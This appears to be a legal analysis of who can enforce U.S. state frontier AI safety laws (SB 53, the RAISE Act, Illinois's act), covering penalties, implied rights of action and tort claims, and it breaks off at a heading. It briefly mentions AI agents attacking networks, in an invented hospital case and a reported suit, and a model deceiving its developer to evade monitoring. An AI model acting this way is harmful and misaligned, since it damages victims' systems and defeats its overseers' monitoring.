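# Who can enforce frontier AI safety statutes: attorney-general enforcement, implied private rights of action and tort claims

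## Background: how a safety statute can reach a private lawsuit

Frontier AI safety statutes are U.S. state laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states leave civil penalties to the attorney general. Someone harmed when a developer breaks one of these laws must therefore persuade a court that the statute also lets private people sue, or sue under another law.

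### What the statutes require

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on a large frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews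 the results before a release. The developer largely decides what to promise on each subject. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as one in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

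The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, copies most of this word for word. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sends the reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail".

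### Penalties, damages and injunctions

A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state. Under both statutes its size depends on the severity of the violation, and none of it goes to a victim. Damages are money that a defendant pays to the person it harmed, and courts measure them mainly by that person's loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, for example to run a safety test before the next release. States often also seek restitution, which returns money to the people a company wrongly got it from, and disgorgement, which makes a company give up the profits it earned from the wrong.

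One lawsuit can seek several of these remedies. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT asked for civil penalties, damages, an injunction and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state wants civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change how OpenAI operates, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

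Both of those suits are public enforcement, in which a government officer decides whether to sue, which violations to pursue and when to settle. In private enforcement, the injured person makes those decisions, finds and pays a lawyer, and keeps what the court awards. The remedies and claims available to each overlap. Private people can also win injunctions, and states can bring claims that private people bring more often. For example, the Florida Attorney General's Office pleads that it has authority to enforce common-law claims (those developed by judges without a statute) in the public interest. Civil penalties, however, are usually available only to the state.

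A legislature can also give its attorney general more or fewer of these tools. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek damages and injunctions as well as penalties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 provides only the civil penalty for breaches of the developer duties described above.

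### The hospital example

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can break into computer networks on its own. The release date is close and the developer skips the test. A few weeks later an AI agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks with little human direction, gets into a hospital's network and disables its computers. No patient comes to harm, but the hospital loses $40 million in repairs and cancelled work. It wants to sue the developer. (The example is invented.)

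The developer broke the statute when it released the model without the promised test. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation even if nobody is harmed. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in either state, but the hospital would get none of that money.

It's less clear that the attack itself triggers any duty under the statutes. The $40 million loss is 4% of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the attack would qualify only if the model deceived its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If that didn't happen, the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to the state. Even a filed report would be exempt from both states' public-records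 laws, so the hospital might learn about the skipped test only from a whistleblower, an investigation, or documents it obtains in its own lawsuit.

There are four ways the hospital might get from the violation to a court.

### An express right of action

A legislature can write into a statute that injured people may sue. California did so for companion chatbots, AI systems that keep up a social relationship with a user. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" may bring a civil action. The plaintiff must prove that a violation caused the injury, but need not separately show that the company was careless. A winning plaintiff can get an injunction, reasonable attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Without the fee award, a $1,000 claim would rarely be worth bringing, because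 each side in an American court normally pays its own lawyers.

Clauses that let private individuals sue are uncommon in recent California technology law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identifies only one new law from the 2026 session with such a clause, SB 1119, which allows a child harmed by a chatbot operator's violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue. The session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

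SB 53 does give employees an express right to sue. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers or violations. If it does, they can seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once an employee shows that the protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

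The hospital is not an employee, so it cannot use this right. If the legislature had used the chatbot law's wording in SB 53, the hospital could recover its full $40 million loss and its legal fees by proving that the developer skipped the test and that skipping it caused the loss.

### An implied right of action

Sometimes a court concludes that a legislature meant to let private people sue even though the statute doesn't say so. The plaintiff is typically someone the statute was meant to protect. The plaintiff must first show that the legislature intended to allow such suits, and states differ in how they test for that intent. The plaintiff must then prove a violation, a loss and a causal link between them, much as under an express right to sue. The usual remedy is damages, but a court may also grant an injunction.

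The hospital could argue that the legislature meant SB 53 to protect victims of hacking, because the findings at the start of the act list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that concerned the legislature. The developer would reply that the legislature chose the attorney general to enforce the act. The hospital's argument would be much harder to make in New York, because the RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action. SB 53 has no comparable sentence, as WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication, notes. If the hospital lost this argument, the claim would fail, however good its evidence about the skipped test.

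### Tort use

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which courts award damages whether or not a special statute exists. The plaintiff here brings an ordinary tort claim and uses a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act to help prove it, without claiming a right to sue under either statute.

In a negligence case, anyone who suffered the harm can sue, but they must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. Under the rule of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can establish a breach of that duty, or at least create a presumption of one. Without this rule, the hospital would need experts to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test. It could still offer the framework as evidence of what this developer considered prudent, but a jury might decide that the company had promised more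 than reasonable care required.

It is debatable whether, and how far, the statutes set a standard of care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 creates a duty of care concrete enough for a court or regulator to judge whether a developer has met it. That seems to overstate the text. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires a developer to make its models reasonably safe. The duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the framework. A cautious company that promises the network test and skips it has violated the statute, while a company that never promised the test may not have.

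Causation would probably be harder to prove. The hospital would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The developer might blame the person who set the agent running, or the hospital's own weak security, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves it free to argue that someone or something else was responsible. It might also argue that negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. The parties would then dispute whether disabled computers count as damaged property. If the hospital won on all these points, it could recover its full $40 million as damages.

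The hospital could also sue for fraud if the developer's published report claimed that the test had taken place. It would need to prove that the developer knew the claim was false or made it recklessly, that the developer meant others to rely on it, and that the hospital did rely on it and lost money as a result. A hospital that chose the model after reading the report would have some evidence of reliance, but one that had never heard of the developer before the attack would have great difficulty proving it. Damages are again the main remedy, and courts can add punitive damages for deliberate deceit.

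### A consumer-protection claim that borrows the violation

States also have general laws against bad business practices, and some of these let a plaintiff sue over a violation of another statute. California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws behind the state's OpenAI suit, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a practice that violates another law can also violate this one. A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. It can win an injunction and restitution but not damages, and only public officers can seek civil penalties.

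That limit would greatly reduce what the hospital could recover. If it had paid the developer $200,000 for access to the model, it could ask for that money back and for an order that the developer run the tests it promises. It could not recover the $40 million that went on repairs and lost work, because the developer never received that money. A hospital that had never paid the developer anything could ask only for an injunction. It would also have to answer the objection that the legislature gave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general and that a borrowed claim is a way around that choice.

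New York's main consumer-protection statute, section 349 of the General Business Law, lets private people sue over deceptive practices, so breaking another law isn't enough by itself. The hospital would have to show that the developer aimed its conduct at consumers, that the conduct was misleading in a way that mattered, and that the deception caused the loss. The skipped test would count as proof that a published promise was false. Unlike the California law, section 349 allows actual damages, so the hospital could seek the $40 million. The parties would then argue over whether a technical safety document on a company's website addresses consumers.

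## What the statutes say about who may sue

The California and New York statutes, and a similar law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026, each devote less than a page to enforcement. All three leave the large penalties to the attorney general, but only New York's and Illinois's include a sentence ruling out a private right of action. None of the three explains how to count violations or expressly empowers the attorney general to make a developer keep its promises.

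### California's penalty section

Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code contains SB 53's whole penalty scheme for developers. In it, the California Legislature exposed a large frontier developer to a civil penalty if the developer does any of four things:

- fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that the act requires, such as the framework, the report that accompanies a new model, or the regular summary of risks from models it uses internally
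- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework"

The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The state recovers it "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General".

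The word "only" applies to lawsuits for the penalty. It clearly stops the hospital, a city or a district attorney from suing for the $1 million. The sentence doesn't mention damages or injunctions, so it can be read either way on whether it also limits who may sue for those. The developer would argue that a legislature this careful about who collects a penalty can't have meant to let anyone sue for damages, which could be far larger. The hospital would answer that the legislature restricted one remedy and left the others alone.

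The act makes a good-faith exception only for false statements. A developer that fails to run a promised test violates the act whether it forgot the test or skipped it to meet a deadline, although skipping it would presumably count as a more severe violation.

Some duties carry no penalty. Every frontier developer, even one with revenue below $500 million, must publish a basic report with a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold and then hid a fatal incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under section 22757.15. Large developers also have duties that are not on the list of four violations that carry penalties, such as keeping unredacted copies of their published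 documents for five years.

### Counting violations

SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation but does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum total penalty is unclear. Suppose the hospital's developer skipped the network test and then published a report implying that it had run it. The attorney general could allege three violations, for a maximum of $3 million: a breach of the framework, a false statement, and a report that lacked the accurate summary the act requires. If a court treated the conduct as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. If each day that the untested model stayed on the market counted as a new violation, the maximum would reach $40 million, the amount of the hospital's loss, after 40 days.

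California judges have also had to decide how to count violations under the Unfair Competition Law, which likewise sets penalties per violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill Corp.)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the sales pitch, however many false statements it contained. That method is less suited to a safety document on a website, because a developer's duty to follow its framework isn't owed to any particular person, and the number of people who read the document has little to do with how dangerous the breach was.

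Counting by model release seems the most natural reading for a skipped test, since the developer carries out assessments and publishes reports model by model. The daily count is harder to defend, because New York and Illinois both wrote daily penalties into another part of their laws, described below. This suggests that drafters specify a daily penalty when they want one.

The act also gives courts little guidance on measuring severity. It doesn't specify whether they should consider actual harm or the developer's intent or wealth. Wealth could matter a great deal, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty.

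### Whether a court could order the test

The attorney general might care more about getting the test done before the next release than about collecting $1 million, but section 22757.15 does not authorize an injunction. The omission looks deliberate, because the same act contains detailed rules on injunctions for employees.

The attorney general could instead ask for one under the Unfair Competition Law, because a breach of SB 53 is on its face an unlawful business practice. A developer could still object that such a claim gets around the legislature's choice of a single, modest remedy. That objection is weaker against the attorney general than against a private plaintiff, because the legislature chose the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

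District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 reserves to the attorney general "a civil penalty described in this section", so read literally, it doesn't stop local prosecutors from seeking the Unfair Competition Law's separate penalty. But the word "only" in SB 53 would then have little effect, and a court might well refuse to allow such suits for that reason.

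### The employee's lawsuit

The California Legislature treated developers' own staff differently, giving safety staff a right to sue over retaliation under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. The section binds frontier developers of any size but protects only these staff, whom the act calls "covered employees". They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The section also forbids contracts and company policies that prevent such reports.

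Oddly, no sentence in the section states outright that an employee may sue. The drafters instead referred to "a civil action brought pursuant to this section" and to a plaintiff "who brings a successful action", which makes the right plain enough. The relief has two parts:

- **An injunction.** The employee can ask a superior court for a temporary or preliminary order. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The court can later issue a permanent injunction. An appeal does not suspend the order.
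- **Attorney's fees.** The court may award reasonable fees to an employee who wins.

The section doesn't mention damages or back pay. An engineer fired for reporting the skipped test could seek an order restoring the job, but would probably add a claim under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, to recover lost wages. SB 53 leaves that law in place, and employees outside the safety team have to rely on it.

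Section 1107.1 protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An engineer who told the hospital or the Office of Emergency Services would have no protection under this section, even though developers must report incidents to that office. The only private lawsuit in SB 53 therefore helps the hospital indirectly, by making it safer for staff to report to the attorney general, who can sue.

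### New York's attorney general and its new office

The current text of the RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Senate companion to A. 9449. The Senate bill became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

Section 1427 lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty on the same four grounds as in California. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. How violations are counted matters even more than in California, because the legislature didn't define "subsequent" either. If the word just means "another", the three violations in the hospital example could cost up to $7 million ($1 million plus $3 million plus $3 million). If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier penalty, the maximum is $1 million for each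 of the three, or $3 million in total. A developer could reasonably argue for the second reading on the ground that higher penalties for repeat offenders make most sense after a warning.

The drafters left out the word "only", but they addressed private plaintiffs directly. No part of the article "shall be construed to establish, authorize or create a private right of action" that is "associated with violations of this article". This leaves the hospital almost no way to sue under the RAISE Act itself. However, the clause is an instruction about how to read the article, and it does not mention negligence, fraud or any other claim that exists without the act.

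The next subsection, which leaves a developer free to blame someone or something else, may even help the hospital a little. It refers to "any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. Shifting the blame would rarely matter in a penalty case, since the state doesn't have to prove harm, though it might affect how severe the violation looked. It matters a great deal in a damages case, so including the subsection suggests that the drafters expected injured people to sue developers under some other law.

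New York's Department of Financial Services can also impose penalties, although law-firm and press summaries disagree on whether it can. Its power covers only failures connected with registration and fees. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the department's new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists details such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. If the company operates without a current statement, submits false information or pays late, the office may, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or uncorrected, plus whatever the company owes.

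A developer that ignored this duty for a full year would owe the office $365,000 plus its unpaid share. The office could not use this power to punish the skipped network test or an unreported incident, which remain with the attorney general.

The office can still affect what the attorney general enforces. It must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. It can also write regulations, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, for example after an incident. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to produce a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a document that the office required by regulation would arguably qualify.

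New York's penalty section, like California's, does not provide for injunctions. The state's attorney general can seek them under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows injunctions, restitution and damages against a business that engages in repeated or persistent illegality. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so releasing one model without a promised test might be enough.

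The amended act has no whistleblower section. A New York employee who suffered retaliation would have to use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general protection for workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's governor signed the third law on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists an effective date of January 1, 2027, but developers don't need to have a framework until 2028.

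The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the other two states' restrictions. The attorney general "exclusively" may sue for the penalty, and another clause provides that the act does not establish a private right of action. The maximum penalties and the daily penalties for registration failures match New York's, though in Illinois the daily penalties belong to the state's emergency management agency. Enforcement money goes into a fund connected with the attorney general's settlements and court orders, so victims again get none of it directly.

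The main addition is a fifth ground for a penalty. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties, and it faces the same penalties if it doesn't. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

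The audit could be the most useful part of the Illinois law for the hospital. A skipped test is hard to discover from outside, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. If the auditor's published findings showed that the developer had departed from its framework, the hospital would at least know what to ask for in a lawsuit under other law. But the report might come a year too late, and the developer could redact the relevant passage if it involved trade secrets or cybersecurity.

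Illinois also forbids retaliation against covered employees, in terms close to California's. But that section provides no remedy of its own, and the clause against private rights of action applies to violations of any part of the act. The General Assembly avoided this gap by amending the state's Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue. The amendment protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law, including employees outside the safety team.

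### How the enforcement powers shrank

The current clauses are weaker than those in the bills that came before them. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have allowed injunctions, ordinary damages and punitive damages. It would also have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have started at about $10 million and risen with the cost of training.

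The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor was narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it let the attorney general seek those training-cost penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the developer had skipped the network test without causing such harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could not have sought SB 1047's large penalty, but could seek SB 53's smaller one immediately. After the attack on the hospital, SB 1047 would have allowed the state to seek damages and a penalty of at least several million dollars, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

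Newsom objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly matched to risk. In his veto message, Newsom called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but later bills reduced the consequences. While SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators had moved toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

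Legislators scaled back SB 53 further before passing it. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a cut that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same negotiations, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which Illinois later adopted in its own form. The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach". Its list of deletions does not include a private right of action, so the developer cannot use it as evidence that legislators considered and removed one for parties like the hospital.

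A change in who receives incident reports may matter as much as the size of the penalty. The marked-up versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that developers would originally have reported critical safety incidents to a system run by the attorney general. The final act sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may but need not forward them to other state agencies. The attorney general, who is the only enforcer of the reporting duty in California, therefore might not see the reports. In Illinois, developers must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

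New York similarly weakened its bill after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, let the attorney general seek an injunction, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act contains none of these provisions. The prohibition would have given the hospital something closer to an ordinary safety standard, though critical harm meant a disaster far larger than the attack on its computers.

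*The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the amendment with the legislature as a condition of approving the bill, and that it brought New York into line with California. Hochul presented the agreement as a step toward a common standard among the leading technology states. Uniformity explains most of the cut in penalties, but it doesn't fully explain the clause against private suits, since California's SB 53 has no such clause.

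At the signing of Illinois's new law, Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting a few companies "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. That reason fits rather awkwardly with the law's enforcement provisions, which give people who bear those costs no right to sue under it. His main point, however, was that states had to act because Congress and the president had not.

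The case for the states' general approach is stronger. John Bailey compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to let developers write their own frameworks, but it has less bearing on who should be able to sue when a developer ignores its framework, or on how much the developer should pay.

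### The three laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Grounds for the main penalty | Missing or deficient document; false statement; unreported incident; breach of own framework | Same as California | Same as California, plus failure to obtain an independent audit |
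| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | Same as New York |
| Who may sue for it | "Only" the attorney general | The attorney general, without the word "only" | "Exclusively" the attorney general |
| No-private-right clause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties an agency can impose | None | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus unpaid costs | Same as New York |
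| Injunction in the penalty section | No | No | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Employee suit over retaliation | Yes, under the act itself | Only under the general whistleblower law | Under the Whistleblower Act, which the AI law amended |

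## When courts infer a right to sue that the legislature did not write

The hospital can bring a claim directly under SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if a court infers a right to sue. American courts inferred such rights fairly often in the 1960s. They rarely do now, and they are especially hard to persuade when a statute assigns enforcement to a public officer.

### How the federal courts changed their minds

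In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Rigsby* (1916), a railway worker fell from a freight car because of a defective handhold. Federal law required railways to keep handholds secure, but it didn't expressly let injured workers sue. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the claim, reasoning that when a company breaks a statute and injures one of the people the statute was especially meant to protect, the law implies a right to damages.

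An implied right of action resembles negligence per se, and early opinions didn't always distinguish the two. But an implied right is a new claim, whereas negligence per se only helps to prove an existing one.

The court went furthest in *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964), in which a shareholder alleged that a company had used misleading documents to win approval for a merger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could already enforce the law, but the justices thought that it couldn't check every document and that private suits would help. They wrote that courts should "be alert to provide such remedies as are necessary" to achieve what Congress wanted. The hospital would have a good case under that approach, because an attorney general's office can't easily discover which tests a developer skipped and a $1 million penalty may not deter a company with billions in revenue.

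*Cort v. Ash* (1975) replaced this broad invitation with four factors:

- whether the plaintiff belongs to the class that Congress especially meant to benefit
- whether there is any sign that Congress intended to create or deny a private remedy
- whether a private remedy fits the purposes of the legislative scheme
- whether the subject is one that federal law traditionally leaves to the states

The four factors didn't last long in their original form. In *Touche Ross v. Redington* (1979), the court refused to let the customers of a failed brokerage sue its accountants under a record-keeping law, and treated congressional intent as the deciding question. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the court completed the change by ruling that courts cannot supply a private remedy Congress did not intend, however useful it would be.

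The U.S. Supreme Court recently applied that rule in *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026). An activist investor wanted to cancel investment funds' restrictions on its voting rights, relying on a section of the Investment Company Act about when courts may undo contracts. The court held, six to three, that the section gave the investor no right to sue. Writing for the court, Justice Barrett looked for wording that focuses on the people protected, but found an instruction to judges. She also relied on the rest of the act, in which Congress had made the SEC the main enforcer and expressly allowed private suits to enforce two other provisions.

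SB 53 and the RAISE Act would do badly under this test. Their central duties state what "a large frontier developer shall" do, and the *Saba* majority treated language about the regulated party as insufficient.

These decisions, however, interpret acts of Congress. Whether California's legislature meant to let people sue is a question of California law, which the state's supreme court has final authority to decide. A federal court would also have to apply California's test, for example if it heard the hospital's suit because the hospital and the developer were from different states. When the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) could not predict how New York would treat a suit over the price of medical records, it sent the question to New York's highest court.

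State courts may adopt federal tests and keep using them after federal courts have moved away from them. New York adopted three of the *Cort* factors in 1983 and still uses a version of them. California uses a stricter test that grew out of a dispute over insurance claims.

### California's test

In *Royal Globe v. Superior Court* (1979), a bare majority of the California Supreme Court found an implied right to sue insurers under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The act listed unfair ways of handling claims, and the state insurance commissioner enforced it. Under the ruling, someone hit by a careless driver could sue the driver's insurer for refusing a fair settlement. The plaintiff had to show only one deliberate violation, although the act referred to violations frequent enough to be a general business practice.

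The court abandoned that rule nine years later in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). Parvaneh Moradi-Shalal was hurt in a car accident, and the other driver's insurer ignored her lawyers' letters. She settled with the driver for $1,800 less than her original demand, then sued the insurer for compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. Chief Justice Lucas wrote that *Royal Globe* had misread the legislature and would keep producing unfair results and expensive duplicate lawsuits.

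Much of the opinion concerned how others had interpreted the same kind of law. Forty-eight states had adopted the model act behind California's statute. Courts in 19 of the other states had considered whether it allowed private suits, and in 17 of those states they had refused to find a right to sue. The drafting history also suggested that no such right was intended. Neither the Legislative Analyst nor the Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan offices that explain bills to California legislators, had mentioned private suits. Lucas called their silence "a strong indication" that the legislature never intended to allow them.

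*Royal Globe* had relied mainly on a clause preserving insurers' liability under other state laws. Lucas cited a Minnesota decision holding that such a clause creates no new claim. The hospital therefore can't base a direct claim on SB 53's own clause preserving other remedies.

The California Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the test in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). Louie Lu, a card dealer, had to put 15% to 20% of his tips into a pool for other casino staff. California's Labor Code forbids employers to take tips and makes every tip "the sole property" of the employee who received it. Lu argued that it would be absurd for the legislature to give workers this property but no way to recover it in court.

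All seven justices ruled against him on that point. They first looked in the text for "unmistakable" language. A statute can meet this standard by stating that a person may sue, or merely by referring to a private lawsuit as a means of enforcement. The wording about property came close, but the law made a violation a misdemeanor and required a state department to enforce it. The justices considered the text ambiguous and turned to the legislative history, which also showed no clear intent to create a private suit. They wrote that a plaintiff with support from neither the text nor the history has a "heavy, perhaps insurmountable" burden.

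Lu also asked the California Supreme Court to use a test from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. The test allows a judge to create a remedy that seems appropriate and necessary to make a statute effective, much as the federal court did in *Borak*. The California court refused to apply the test to violations of statutes. It left Lu free to pursue other remedies, including an ordinary tort claim over the tips, which is separate from the right to sue under the statute.

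### SB 53 under the California test

A court would begin with the penalty section. Even if it accepted that the word "only" restricts penalties and has no bearing on damages, the section would still be silent about damages, and California courts do not infer a right to sue from silence alone. Lu lost under the tip law even though that law did not contain the word "only".

Lu also had much stronger statutory text than the hospital did, because the legislature had declared that the tips belonged to him. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, which would benefit the public in general. It doesn't declare that anyone is entitled to a safe model, a completed test or compensation.

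The whistleblower section further weakens the hospital's argument for an implied right to sue. It lets employees sue by referring to a civil action, and the California Supreme Court described such references as the more common way to create a private right. SB 53 therefore uses a recognized method for employees but nothing like it in the chapter on developers' duties. The hospital could reply that retaliation is a different wrong that needs its own remedy. But the court in *Lu* drew a similar inference from a 2000 bill that amended the tip law without mentioning private suits, while also amending another part of the Labor Code that did refer to employees' lawsuits.

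The legislative history doesn't help the hospital either. The Legislative Counsel's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, describes a civil penalty for noncompliance "to be enforced by the Attorney General". The digest of an early version of SB 1047, on LegiPlex, described its penalty in nearly the same way. Legislators who relied on these summaries would have had little reason to think they were voting for private lawsuits.

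The late amendments to SB 53 also make an implied right to sue for damages look unlikely. Besides cutting the maximum penalty, legislators excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly committee that analyzed the bill. Legislators who limited developers' exposure in these ways probably did not intend to subject them to uncapped damages without saying so.

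The hospital has to show that the legislature intended to allow private suits. The developer therefore doesn't need to show that legislators considered and rejected a private right of action, and the committee's list doesn't prove that they did.

### What the chatbot law adds

The developer's clearest evidence would be SB 243, the companion-chatbot law that expressly lets injured people sue. The same legislature passed both SB 243 and SB 53. The Senate gave SB 243 its final vote on September 11, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025), and agreed to the final text of SB 53 two days later (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

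The California Legislature also put SB 243 in Division 8 of the Business and Professions Code, the division that contains SB 53's rules for developers. SB 243 defines artificial intelligence in the same words that SB 53 uses for an artificial intelligence model. Both laws have a clause making their duties cumulative with other law, so the drafters of SB 243 evidently didn't think such a clause could replace an express right to sue.

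Legislators openly discussed the private right to sue in SB 243. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) listed only two key issues, one of which was whether to let injured individuals sue. The Legislative Counsel wrote in its digest that the bill would authorize a civil action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's later analysis, *SB 300*, again listed that right in its summary of existing law. This record is useful for interpreting silence, because it indicates that official summaries mention a right to sue when a California AI law creates one.

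This counts against the hospital because it is strong evidence of how the legislature drafts. In *Moradi-Shalal* and *Lu*, the court endorsed a comparison with a 1941 statute on unfair business practices to show that legislators knew how to create a private claim. A law on AI from the same week is a much closer comparison.

It is weaker evidence of why legislators left the right out of SB 53. The bills had different lead authors and dealt with different harms. A chatbot user's injury may be too small to attract a lawyer unless the law offers a minimum award and legal fees. Victims of a catastrophe would have large losses and might have ordinary tort claims worth bringing, so legislators could have left out a private right because they thought those victims didn't need one. But that explanation doesn't support the hospital's direct claim, since it assumes victims would sue under other law.

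### The best argument for an implied right in California

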